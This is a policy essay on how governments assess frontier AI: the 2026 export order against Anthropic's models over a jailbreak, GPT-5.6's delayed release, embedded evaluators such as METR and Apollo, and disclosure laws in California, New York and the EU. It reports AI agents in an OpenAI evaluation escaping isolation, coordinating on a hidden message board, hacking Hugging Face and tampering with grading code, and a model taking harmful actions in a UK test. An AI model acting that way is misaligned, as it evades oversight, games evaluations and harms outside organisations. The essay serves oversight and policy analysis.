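The episode strongly supports the argument's second step. Amazon had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, and Anthropic was preparing to go public. Either company could still have been right, but officials needed someone with no financial stake to run the comparison and explain what it meant.

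### Why the order rested on weak legal ground

Lutnick used an "is informed" letter, a private notice telling a company that it needs a licence for a particular export. The government has long had this tool, but Just Security considers the breadth of this order unprecedented. Lutnick cited one legal provision that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security, and another that concerns exports that might reach military-intelligence users in certain countries.

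The letter could apply to people inside the United States because of a rule on "deemed exports", which counts giving controlled technology to a foreign national on American soil as exporting it to that person's home country. But people who use Fable 5 over the internet never receive the model. They send requests and get answers back, while the weights stay on the company's servers.

Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* doubts that Commerce had the authority it claimed. In 2016 the department's export bureau said that "potential access" to a technology does not count as releasing it. The deemed-export rule also excludes object code, the version of a program that a computer runs, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it.

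Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) cites three advisory opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, under which remote use of cloud software is not an export if no technology or source code is transferred. A bill before Congress, the Remote Access Security Act, would give the bureau power over remote access, which suggests its sponsors think the bureau lacks that power now.

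A foreign laboratory might copy some of Fable 5's abilities without seeing its weights through distillation, which means training its own model on Fable 5's answers. This danger is real, and Commerce could argue that it makes AI different from ordinary software. But it doesn't easily turn an answer into an "export" under the existing rules, and it doesn't explain why a provision about military intelligence should cover a Canadian employee of a law-technology company. Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to overturn the order.

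The letter also let Commerce act with little review. Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the export bureau, told a House committee in July that there had been no interagency review and that none was required, according to S&P Global (2026). The State, Defense and Energy departments review export licence applications, but an "is informed" letter doesn't need their formal approval. Commerce officials could therefore restrict the models without first defending their evidence to other departments.

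Four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick for that evidence on 18 June. They asked which technical evaluations supported the order, whether unrestricted models had similar abilities, whether Commerce had tested all models against the same standard, and who in the administration could restore access (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations*, 2026). A testing body is well placed to answer all but the last of these questions.

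### What CAISI knew and who decided

The United States already had a testing body, CAISI. Transformer reports that CAISI seems to have tested the model days before it went offline, and that its director at the time, Chris Fall, was reportedly briefed on the model's capabilities. Lutnick acted at Trump's direction, and Transformer describes the decision as the result of a struggle between people the president listened to. Politico's list of the officials involved in the first discussions included Lutnick, Bessent, Kessler, the national cyber director and several White House aides, but nobody from CAISI. Fall held technical meetings with Anthropic and administration officials the following Monday, three days after the order.

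Kessler gave the House committee a different account, saying the order "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the department's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model. When members asked whether the export bureau had done its own analysis, Kessler said that CAISI handles such assessments. Both accounts could be partly true. CAISI may have reported that the model was very good at hacking, which would support a restriction, without anyone asking it how much Amazon's jailbreak mattered. CAISI's report might show what happened, but also in June, the administration stopped CAISI from publishing its assessments.

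The third step of the argument therefore needs correcting. The government had testers who knew the model, but no procedure required the people in charge to consult them before acting. The failure seems to have come more from gaps in authority and procedure than from a lack of skill.

The people making the decision still lacked expertise, though. According to press accounts relayed by Herrera and Nolan, officials insisted on safeguards for Fable 5 that nobody could bypass. Many security experts say every current model is vulnerable to some jailbreak and that there is no known technical fix, which suggests the officials either hadn't consulted experts or hadn't listened to them. Expertise was also shrinking elsewhere in the government. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) reports that the administration had cut the staff of the cyber defence agency CISA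 by a third and forced out nearly all its senior career officials.

The testers had more influence once the government began negotiating with Anthropic about a fix. A US official told Axios that CAISI and the NSA judged Anthropic's changes inadequate, which led to further work. Anthropic trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that screens requests, and says the classifier blocks the technique from Amazon's report more than 99 percent of the time. The classifier also makes Fable 5 refuse more harmless requests during ordinary programming.

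On 26 June Lutnick allowed a list of approved organisations to use Mythos 5 again. He kept the right to change the list "at any time", according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned the next day after an absence of almost three weeks. Political pressure also helped, since Bessent and the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, had urged Commerce to work with Anthropic on reopening access.

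Anthropic also says that CAISI's researchers tested both the old and the new safeguards and agreed that they were "extraordinarily strong". If so, the government's own testers thought highly of the safeguards whose weakness had supposedly caused the emergency. But this account comes from the company CAISI was testing, and it is hard to reconcile with the official's statement that CAISI had found Anthropic's changes inadequate.

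In July Mythos 5 took harmful actions against real organisations during the UK AISI test described earlier. That test ran without the usual cyber safeguards, so it doesn't prove that Fable 5 was unsafe for the public. Still, public accounts of the June negotiations are almost entirely about whether users could get around the safeguards, and hardly mention what the model might do without being asked. A full characterisation would have covered both, but the negotiators focused on the problem that Amazon had happened to report.

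### GPT-5.6: a delay without an order

While Anthropic's models were offline, OpenAI was preparing to release GPT-5.6. On 26 June it announced that, at the government's request, it would begin with "a limited preview for a small group of trusted partners". There were about 20 partners, according to *OpenAI wins US clearance for a broad GPT-5.6 rollout* (Stan, 2026).

| | Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | GPT-5.6 |
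|---|---|---|
| How the government acted | export-control letter, backed by penalties | a request, which OpenAI accepted |
| When | three days after release | before general release |
| Who raised the concern | Amazon and other companies | White House cyber and science offices |
| Who had access in the meantime | nobody for two weeks, then approved organisations (Mythos 5 only) | about 20 partners |
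| General release | 1 July (Fable 5) | 9 July |

Accounts conflict on whether the government approved GPT-5.6. Stan reported that the Commerce Department had cleared it. A White House official disputed this, telling Axios that "no such permission is required or granted" and that release decisions rest entirely with the companies (*Scoop*, 2026). But OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had told staff that the administration would approve the preview's customers case by case, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 gets staggered release after Trump administration cites national security concerns* (2026).

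The official was right about what the June executive order says. But OpenAI had just watched its main rival lose its best models overnight, and only an unusually brave company would have refused. OpenAI did object publicly, saying that this kind of process should not "become the long-term default", according to DW.

The delay may well have been sensible. It lasted less than two weeks, some customers had access throughout, and the administration reportedly wanted to give intelligence agencies time to identify threats before criminals and hostile governments could use the model. But CAISI was only peripherally involved, and the government didn't explain what it had found or why it was satisfied. The White House denies having made a decision, so it doesn't have to justify one. Outsiders therefore can't tell whether the delay was a well-judged precaution or just a nervous reaction.

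### The Hugging Face break-in

In July, AI agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation escaped their test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI disclosed the incident on 21 July. CNAS calls it the first publicly known case of AI models escaping an isolated test, gaining unauthorised internet access and hacking another organisation.

Early press reports, including Rozen's, described a single agent. But the evaluator METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) found that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had been communicating on an unsanctioned message board, and that about 700 of them had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored. In a statement quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (2026), OpenAI also said that on 19 July five agents had changed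 evaluation settings and retrieved private grading code on its own research computers. A government relying on a company's internal test scores would have little chance of noticing such interference.

Officials could not easily check any of this for themselves. They would have needed the logs, which OpenAI held, to confirm how many agents took part. CAISI's agreement with OpenAI is voluntary and gives CAISI no power to demand them. Criminal investigators can get a warrant only once they suspect a crime, and they would then need specialists to interpret what they had seized.

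Better testing before release would not necessarily have prevented the break-in. Export controls determine who may receive a technology, and the June order is about access to models before their wider release. Neither covers the safety of a developer's own experiments. A government laboratory with early access might have noticed that the agents tended to ignore their limits, but it might equally have had an accident of its own, as UK AISI did that same month. An inspector with the right to examine how a company isolates its tests would have had a better chance of preventing the break-in, provided the inspector knew what to look for. This example supports giving a government both expertise and authority.

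California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards, as the Los Angeles Times reported in *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards* (2026). A lawsuit can force a company to hand over internal records that the state cannot routinely access, and it can make other developers more careful. But it starts after the harm, and the court will have to decide which precautions a competent developer would have taken in July 2026. OpenAI can call on its own engineers to answer that question, while California will probably have to find outside experts.

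Aviation offers an older example of a regulator that knew too little about what it was approving. The US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) lets Boeing employees do much of the work of certifying Boeing's aircraft. On the 737 MAX, Boeing added software called MCAS that could push the plane's nose down on the basis of a single faulty sensor. Two crashes, in October 2018 and March 2019, killed 346 people. The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international panel convened by the FAA, concluded in 2019 that the FAA had known too little about MCAS to assess Boeing's work on it independently. Governments that rely on AI developers' own safety tests are in a similar position. However, the FAA had the legal power to refuse approval and ground the planes, and it had detailed safety standards built up over decades. US officials have no comparable approval power over AI models, and nobody has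 yet worked out equivalent standards for them.

### Whether more expertise would make the state too powerful

Some people worry that a government that is better at finding faults in AI models will interfere more often, or use the faults as a pretext. This worry has some basis. In February the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" after the company refused to drop contract terms that prohibited using its models for domestic mass surveillance and fully autonomous weapons. A federal judge found the label an unconstitutional abuse of power, according to the Brennan Center. Some people suspect that the same dispute influenced the June order, although the administration's allies deny it.

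Officials have also noticed that threatening export controls can be useful. Kessler told Congress that companies now know the bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary process. *Emil Michael says export controls can keep AI labs in line* (Stan, 2026) reported in October that the Pentagon's chief technology officer took a similar view.

The government didn't need much expertise to overreach in June. Its power came from export law, and the people who used it largely bypassed the experts. A well-informed CAISI report might have restrained them, for example by explaining that weaker models could do the same things. But expertise doesn't guarantee restraint, because every current model has some jailbreak, and a skilled tester who wants an excuse to restrict a company can always find one of these jailbreaks. Companies therefore need rules that apply the same test to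 everyone and require the government to give reasons they can challenge in court.

The opposite worry is that industry will capture an expert agency, especially if the agency's staff hope to work for developers later. Sacks has accused Anthropic of pursuing a "regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". But industry can also influence a government that has no expert agency. Sacks left the White House in March, yet according to media reports cited by the Brennan Center, he persuaded Trump to hold back the executive order in May. He reportedly dropped his objection after the maximum testing period fell from 90 days to 30.

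A government with too little money may also come to depend on the companies it examines. In the June settlement, Anthropic promised staff to work alongside government evaluators, a "significant compute allocation" for government testing, and evaluations and tools that officials could use across the industry. These offers are valuable, and CAISI would find it hard to refuse them on its current budget. But if it accepted them, it would be testing Anthropic's models, and perhaps those of its competitors, partly with Anthropic's staff and computers.

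Anthropic is also working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners to draft a scale for the severity of jailbreaks. The scale would measure how much a jailbreak lets someone do beyond what existing tools allow, how many kinds of attack it enables, how easily someone could turn it into a real attack, and how easy it is to find. Bailey proposes attaching a fixed government response to each level of severity. With such a scale, officials in June would have had to ask whether weaker models could do the same things. But if the companies both write the scale and supply the scores, they will effectively decide when the government may act against them. To prevent that, the government needs its own testers who can run the comparison with weaker models.

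## Relying on outside evaluators

A government without enough testers of its own could rely on outside evaluators. METR, Apollo Research and a few similar organizations already employ specialists in testing frontier models, and governments already use them. METR works with UK AISI, belongs to a NIST consortium and gives the EU AI Office technical help. If such organizations can be trusted to examine the leading companies, the US government might not need to compete for the same scarce staff. How far it can trust them depends on who pays them, who grants them access, and who decides what they may publish.

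### Four kinds of evaluator

Developers often invite specialists to test a model shortly before release and report the results in the model's system card. OpenAI has supported such tests since GPT-4. For GPT-5, it arranged outside assessments of the model's ability to deceive, attack computer systems and plan laboratory work, among other things. Apollo Research tested GPT-5.6 for strategic deception and sabotage, according to its *Scheming research*.

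An embedded evaluator works inside the company for weeks or months, has access to more than the finished model, and has some right to publish its own report. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) gives three reasons for embedding evaluators: some of the worst risks may arise while a company is using a model internally, long before release; many risks depend on the company's monitoring and procedures as much as on the model; and a model may recognise that it is being tested. Apollo notes that testing the final version of a model could not have caught the Hugging Face break-in, which happened much earlier in development.

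A state could also license evaluators, as a bill on "verification organisations" proposes. Officials would decide who was qualified, but the developer would probably still choose an evaluator from the approved list and pay for the work. Companies choose and pay their financial auditors in much the same way, which gives the auditors a reason to keep their clients happy.

Finally, the government could turn to a research centre that it already funds and that does little work for anyone else.

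| | Hired by the developer | Embedded in the company | Licensed by the state | Government-funded research centre |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | usually the developer | varies, but the developer often supplies free computing | probably the developer | the government |
| Who grants access | the developer | the developer | the developer, unless a law compels it | the developer, unless a law compels it |
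| Who may publish | the developer, and the evaluator if their agreement allows | the evaluator, after redactions | depends on the law | depends on the sponsoring agency |
| Who can end the work | the developer | the developer | the developer can switch firms, and the state can withdraw a licence | the sponsoring agency |

Refusing payment from a developer makes an evaluator more independent, but the developer still has influence because the evaluator needs permission to conduct future evaluations.

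### What Anthropic and OpenAI agreed to

In September 2026, Anthropic's Dario Amodei called for a slowdown and for outside evaluators to work inside the leading companies. OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised independent evaluators "employee-like access" at his company.

Anthropic announced its arrangement on 15 October in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). It gave six METR staff employee-like access and compared them to the examiners who work inside large banks. Anthropic can't veto their reports, though it can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators get less access and more limited rights to publish. The comparison is generous to Anthropic, because bank examiners work for the government and banks can't remove them.

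OpenAI followed on 16 November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which named four assessors: Apollo Research, METR, Transluce (a nonprofit research lab) and Goodfire (a company that studies what happens inside models as they run). Each works within an agreed scope and publishes independently, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication. Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that OpenAI had already asked in September for time to fix any problems before assessors publish them. A short delay makes sense when a report describes a weakness that attackers could use, but it is harder to justify when the finding is that a company's monitoring is poor.

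The four assignments differ considerably. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether models try to undermine the company's control over them. METR will choose its own priorities as it looks for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning, the stage of training that rewards a model for good results. Apollo and METR also plan to test OpenAI's monitoring systems. Goodfire will study the models' internal activity, mainly for OpenAI's researchers. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, thinks this looks a lot like contract work. That seems right, although Goodfire will also publish some of what it learns.

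Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* gives the most detailed published terms for an outside evaluation. For six weeks from early December, Transluce's staff can study a few models, including at least one that OpenAI uses only internally, and can read the models' raw chains of thought (the reasoning a model writes out before it answers). They can also review some of OpenAI's own alignment tests. OpenAI approves the staff and decides on any request for more access, but Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI refused. Transluce takes no payment, though OpenAI covers the computing costs. A fuller assessment should follow in early 2027, but its details are not yet settled, so Transluce will be negotiating access for it while writing the report on the first.

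The agreement also prevents Transluce from publishing results about internal-only models. If it found that one of these models was deceiving its testers, it could tell the safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, which will receive the unredacted report, but not the public. Transluce's summary of the terms doesn't mention any report to the government.

Apollo's terms give it some protection if OpenAI dislikes its findings. OpenAI may ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how the redactions affect its conclusions. The rule for conversations with employees is stricter, and Apollo can publish what it learns from them only if OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI declines to confirm something, Apollo can say so.

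In NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), critics say this falls well short of Altman's promise. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the safety research group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seem able to talk to employees and that none can read the company's internal Slack messages. If an employee who isn't on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees, that no standards yet exist for this work, and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Transluce itself says its access isn't comparable to an employee's.

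An engineer with doubts about a safety test is unlikely to raise them with an outsider who must first tell management. Still, no law required OpenAI to give outsiders access, and these assessors will see much more than they could through the public interface.

### METR's estimate of Anthropic's acceleration

METR had begun a large investigation at Anthropic two months before the October announcement. It published the results on 5 November in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR wanted to know whether Anthropic's models were improving faster than before, and how much of any acceleration came from AI doing part of the research. If better AI speeds up building the next model, progress could compound, and people might have less and less time to check each model before the next one arrives.

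The investigation took 11 weeks. METR interviewed about 15 employees and examined data on training, computing power, staffing and the benchmark scores of unreleased models. However, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR did not have unrestricted access to Anthropic's systems or unreleased models. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports that METR is funded by donations and accepts no payment for its work, although AI companies give it free use of their models.

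METR measured how fast Anthropic's models were improving using Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Scores rose 1.9 times as fast after October 2025 as before, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, according to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026).

Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, points out that the scores of Anthropic's unreleased models rule out the explanation that the company made one big jump with its Mythos models and otherwise progressed at its usual rate. Someone without internal access, who looked only at released models, could still argue for that explanation.

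The estimate depends a good deal on the method, however. Lorica reports that other reasonable ways of analysing the benchmarks give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and that including other developers' models lowers the figure to 1.4. One possible reason is that Anthropic's earlier scores understated what its models could do, which would make the later rise look too steep. The estimate also applies to well-specified tasks that software can mark, and progress on messier work may be slower. METR settled on "around twice", with wide uncertainty and some disagreement among its staff.

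METR confidently ruled out growth in computing power as the explanation. It guesses that AI accounts for about 80 percent of the acceleration, though that figure is much less certain than the acceleration itself. If Anthropic is moving at 2.0 times its old pace, AI accounts for 0.8 of the extra 1.0, and without AI's help the company would be moving at about 1.2 times its old pace.

METR also checked what Anthropic had told the public. In its August risk report, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its research a good deal, "but not yet by a factor of 2". METR could also read a private version, in which Anthropic was less certain. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic's central estimate there was just below two and that it called a higher figure than two "plausible", though it thought the estimate was more likely too high than too low. From figures in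 the private version, METR calculated that one of Anthropic's leading indicators implied a speedup of 1.97 times.

The public sentence was therefore defensible, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean 1.3. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) concluded that the public report "overall understates" the acceleration. METR agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's models was low as of 15 July, but thought the company might already have crossed its own early-warning threshold by then. On 10 November Anthropic said in an amended securities filing that it had met its safety policy's threshold for AI-accelerated progress. It based this on what it expected from future models, and the filing doesn't show whether METR's review influenced the decision.

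In May, the outside evaluator METR (2026) had already found that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, and expected the company to revise the public version. Anthropic deserves some credit for inviting METR back with deeper access after this criticism.

### What readers could not check

Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information from METR's November report, and it redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. METR could disclose that material had been redacted and whether its findings depended on it. It also published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

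Readers can therefore see roughly where the gaps are. They can examine the benchmark analysis and decide whether they prefer 1.9 or 1.4. METR also found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration, but Mowshowitz notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis behind that finding. Whether a bottleneck exists may matter more to a government than the current speed, because a shortage of computing power or data could give officials more time to act.

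Reports don't have to be redacted this heavily. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* examined risks from AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR said that no redactions had affected anything important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise.

Anthropic described the November redactions as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a fair reason to keep the material from the public, since publishing it could speed up the process METR was worried about, but a much weaker reason to keep it from government experts bound to secrecy. Mowshowitz endorses the journalist Kelsey Piper's suggestion that Congress subpoena Anthropic.

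METR says that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations and that researchers at both organisations were unsure how to combine them. A second group of specialists might therefore reach a different conclusion from the same evidence. So far, the public has to rely on METR's interpretation of it.

### The White House Accord on Super Intelligence

The companies have also promised President Trump that they will use outside evaluators. On 29 September Trump and executives of six companies signed the two-page White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) lists the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The list includes Meta, which has no testing agreement with CAISI, but omits Microsoft, which has one.

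The accord says companies that train and deploy frontier models should have four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor a model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including cyber, biological and chemical risks. Companies should also ensure that models don't hack or access systems in unintended ways.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and that the company fixes the problems they reveal.
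3. An independent external auditor or evaluator assesses whether the controls work.
4. An independent committee of the board receives reports from everyone involved and makes sure that the company fixes what they find.

This is a sensible way to run a company, because if an agent escaped from a test and the engineers played it down, the internal team, the auditor and the board committee could each object. But if the committee also chose to do nothing, the accord offers no obvious next step. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements, and Mascellino's account mentions no penalty for breaking it or body to enforce it. The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026) reports that Trump was also considering a 10-person board to police the safety of AI tools, but did not say who might sit on it.

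The accord may still have had some effect. According to Mowshowitz, OpenAI presents its November agreements as a way of keeping the commitments it made in the accord. But those agreements also show how much the accord leaves to the companies, since OpenAI chose the assessors, negotiated what each would examine and kept the final say on access. The signatories agreed to meet regularly to develop standards, and they acknowledged in the text that it may eventually make sense to turn the measures into law.

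### Federally funded research centres

The Federation of American Scientists has proposed that the Defense Department designate federally funded research and development centres as outside assessors that don't depend on developers. These centres are private or university-run organisations that do long-term work for the government, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, Carnegie Mellon's Software Engineering Institute and a national-security centre run by MITRE. The proposal responds to the June executive order, which lets the NSA's director both help set the threshold for a "covered" model and apply it.

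A centre would test the model and report to federal officials with security clearances, who would still make the final decision. The Federation compares this to FedRAMP, the programme through which the government approves cloud services for its agencies.

The centres' agreements with their sponsors restrict outside work, so the centres don't depend on payments from AI developers and have no stake in whether a particular model counts as covered. They also have secure facilities, experience in AI and cybersecurity, and existing relationships with the agencies involved. An embedded evaluator has few of these advantages. The centres can also hire outside the federal salary scale that makes hiring so hard for CAISI, because their employees aren't civil servants.

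The Federation accepts that another assessor would take time and money, but considers this manageable because the centres already have contracts, staff and buildings. It may be too optimistic about time, since the process is still voluntary and a developer may choose not to take part if the extra step takes several weeks. Experience in cybersecurity also doesn't guarantee skill at elicitation, and a centre that tests a frontier model badly could give official backing to a wrong answer.

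Even centres that are independent of developers might hesitate to tell the NSA that its threshold is in the wrong place, because the NSA is part of the Defense Department, which would choose the centres and already pays for much of their work. The proposal would still be an improvement, because now nobody outside the agencies that run the process has the job of looking for such mistakes. But it wouldn't address biological risks or accidents inside a developer's own laboratory, which the June order doesn't cover.

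### What a government would still need

Outside evaluators can take over much of the work. They are probably better placed than CAISI to study how a company trains and monitors its models, because that takes months on site and CAISI has only a few dozen people. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR worked out how many agents had taken part. An agency could reasonably leave investigations like these to outsiders and spend its time on threats to national security.

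The government itself, or research centres with cleared staff, would have to assess threats that involve classified information. METR and Transluce can test whether a model deceives its users, but they can't compare its answers with classified weapons data or know which power station a foreign government has been probing.

Outside evaluators also have no legal powers. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if evaluators lack access or resources, or if their findings have little influence on a company's decisions. An evaluator who finds a serious problem can tell management, then the board, and then, if the agreement allows it, the public. But the evaluator can't order the company to stop, and the company can decline to renew the arrangement. Only a government can give evaluators a right of access that the company can't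 end after an unfavorable report.

Even a government that left all the testing to others would need people who could judge the results. An official using METR's November assessment to decide whether to ask Congress for new powers would need to know why including other companies' models lowers the estimate from 1.9 to 1.4, whether faster progress on well-specified tasks is likely to carry over to real research, and which of the redacted evidence would settle the matter. A company's lobbyist would have a ready answer to each question. CAISI probably employs people who could check those answers, but it has no legal right to see the evidence that Anthropic redacted.

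## What developers must disclose, and to whom

CAISI sees what developers agree to show it, but the EU, California and New York have passed laws that require disclosure. The EU AI Act's disclosure duties have applied since August 2025. California's rules took effect in January 2026, and New York's take effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also passed a frontier AI law, according to the American Enterprise Institute's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026).

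### What different disclosures are good for

What people can do with a disclosure depends on what it contains, who receives it and when. If a power company learns a week before release that a model can break into its control software, its engineers have a week to fix the flaw. The company might not find out until after an attack if the developer only disclosed this in its annual report.

| What the developer discloses | Who can use it best | When it helps most | What they can do with it |
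|---|---|---|---|
| How it intends the model to behave | customers and the public | before people rely on the model | recognise and report behaviour that departs from the intention |
| Test results | regulators and outside evaluators | before release | find weak tests and ask for better ones |
| Safety plans | regulators and the public | before the company builds a riskier model | hold the company to its promises |
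| Incidents | a government body first, then other developers and the public | within hours or days | warn possible victims and prevent a repeat |
| Internal use of models | regulators | while the model is still inside the company | learn about risks that no customer could notice |

When a company reports that its model passed biological weapons tests, the public learns little more than that the tests took place. An outside evaluator with the logs might discover that the testers gave the model too little computing time, and a regulator with legal powers could make the company repeat the tests. But wider disclosure isn't always better, because if a log shows how a model built a working attack, a criminal could learn from it too.

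Internal use is the easiest of these to overlook. The agents that broke into Hugging Face in July ran partly on a research prototype that OpenAI had never released, so no customer could have reported a fault in it.

### California's SB 53

In 2024 Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047, a bill that would have required yearly third-party audits and a way to shut models down, according to the San Francisco news site Mission Local. He then asked three academic leaders for advice. The resulting study, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025), recommended an approach called "trust but verify", in which companies publish information about their models and independent parties check it. It named whistleblower protections, third-party evaluations and public information-sharing as the main tools.

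Newsom signed a narrower bill, SB 53, in September 2025. According to an analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee, legislators made three concessions to satisfy opponents. They dropped independent audits that would have started in 2030, raised the annual revenue at which a developer counts as large from $100 million to $500 million, and cut the maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million. The law therefore requires companies to publish information but does much less to ensure that anyone checks it.

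The law's text, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53* (2025), applies to anyone who has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations, including later fine-tuning. A large developer has four main duties:

- It must publish a safety framework, follow it, and review it every year. The framework has to describe the company's approach to ten subjects, such as dangerous capability levels, outside assessors, the security of unreleased weights, and risks from internal use. If the company changes the framework materially, it has 30 days to publish the new version with its reasons.
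- When it releases a new or substantially modified model, it must publish a report that summarises its assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part.
- It must send the Governor's Office of Emergency Services (Cal OES) a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use. The default is every three months, but the company can specify another reasonable schedule.
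- It must report a "critical safety incident" to Cal OES within 15 days of discovering it. If someone is in imminent danger of death or serious injury, it has 24 hours to tell an appropriate authority, such as the police.

Smaller frontier developers must also report incidents and publish a basic report with facts such as a model's release date and intended uses. All frontier developers may redact trade secrets and details whose release would endanger security. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as they safely can, and keep the unredacted version for five years.

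Most of these duties depend on the definition of catastrophic risk, which is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve the model giving expert-level help with a weapon of mass destruction, committing a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human supervision, or escaping its developer's or user's control. A thousand separate cyberattacks that each did $10 million of damage would fall outside the definition, even though the total would be $10 billion.

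SB 53 also protects whistleblowers, mainly employees whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. They can tell the attorney general or a federal authority about a specific and substantial danger, even if the company has broken no law. Large developers must also give these employees an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates on the company's response to a complaint. If an employee shows that speaking up contributed to a punishment, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have done the same anyway.

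*California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) reports criticism that late amendments narrowed who qualifies for protection. "Illusion" is too strong, because safety staff have substantial protections and other employees keep their general right to report lawbreaking. But an engineer outside the safety staff who notices that nobody is monitoring a dangerous experiment may have no violation to report, and the bill no longer covers contractors, as an earlier version did.

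Only the attorney general can sue for a penalty, which can reach $1 million per violation. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so a smaller developer that hides an incident breaks the law but can't be fined under it.

### New York's RAISE Act and the EU's rules

New York Governor Kathy Hochul approved the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 on the condition that legislators amend it. She signed the final version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm alert *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* explains that the amendments brought the act closer to California's law, partly by defining large developers by revenue instead of computing power.

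New York differs most in what it gives the agency that receives disclosures. A new office in the Department of Financial Services will administer the act and can write detailed rules. Large developers must file a statement with the department that identifies the company and, if it is closely held, its owners. They also pay a fee towards the cost of overseeing them, according to the Cybersecurity Law Report's *Preparing for Compliance With the NY Raise Act*. California's law creates no such register or fee. New York's office could therefore know which developers should be reporting and have money to hire people who can understand the reports.

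Other parts of the act are weaker. MultiState's *New York Finalizes AI Safety Law After Last-Minute Negotiations (RAISE Act)* notes that the final version omits third-party audits and whistleblower protections and sets lower fines than originally proposed. The attorney general can enforce the act, but private citizens can't sue under it, according to IRMI, a publisher for the insurance industry.

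The EU AI Act gives its regulator more information than either state does. Providers of general-purpose models must keep technical documentation that the EU AI Office can request, inform companies that build on the model, and publish a summary of the training data. Some open-source models are exempt from the first two duties. Developers of models with systemic risk must also test them, reduce serious risks, protect the models from theft and report serious incidents "without undue delay". The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of California's threshold.

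Companies that sign the EU's Code of Practice, published in July 2025, have two days to report a serious disruption of critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to health, property or the environment. They also send the AI Office their full safety framework and a detailed report on each model. They publish summaries only where this is necessary to assess or reduce systemic risks, so the public may learn less than the regulator does.

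| | California | New York | EU |
|---|---|---|---|
| In effect | since January 2026 | from January 2027 | duties since August 2025, fines since August 2026 |
| Who has the most duties | developers with revenue above $500 million | large developers, defined by revenue | developers of models with systemic risk |
| What the public gets | safety framework and model reports | safety framework and model reports | training-data summary, some safety summaries |
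| What the government gets | incident reports and internal-use summaries | ownership statement and incident reports | full safety documents and incident reports |
| Incident deadline | 15 days, or 24 hours if life is in danger | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days under the code |
| Whistleblower protection | mainly safety staff | none in the act | the EU's general whistleblower directive |
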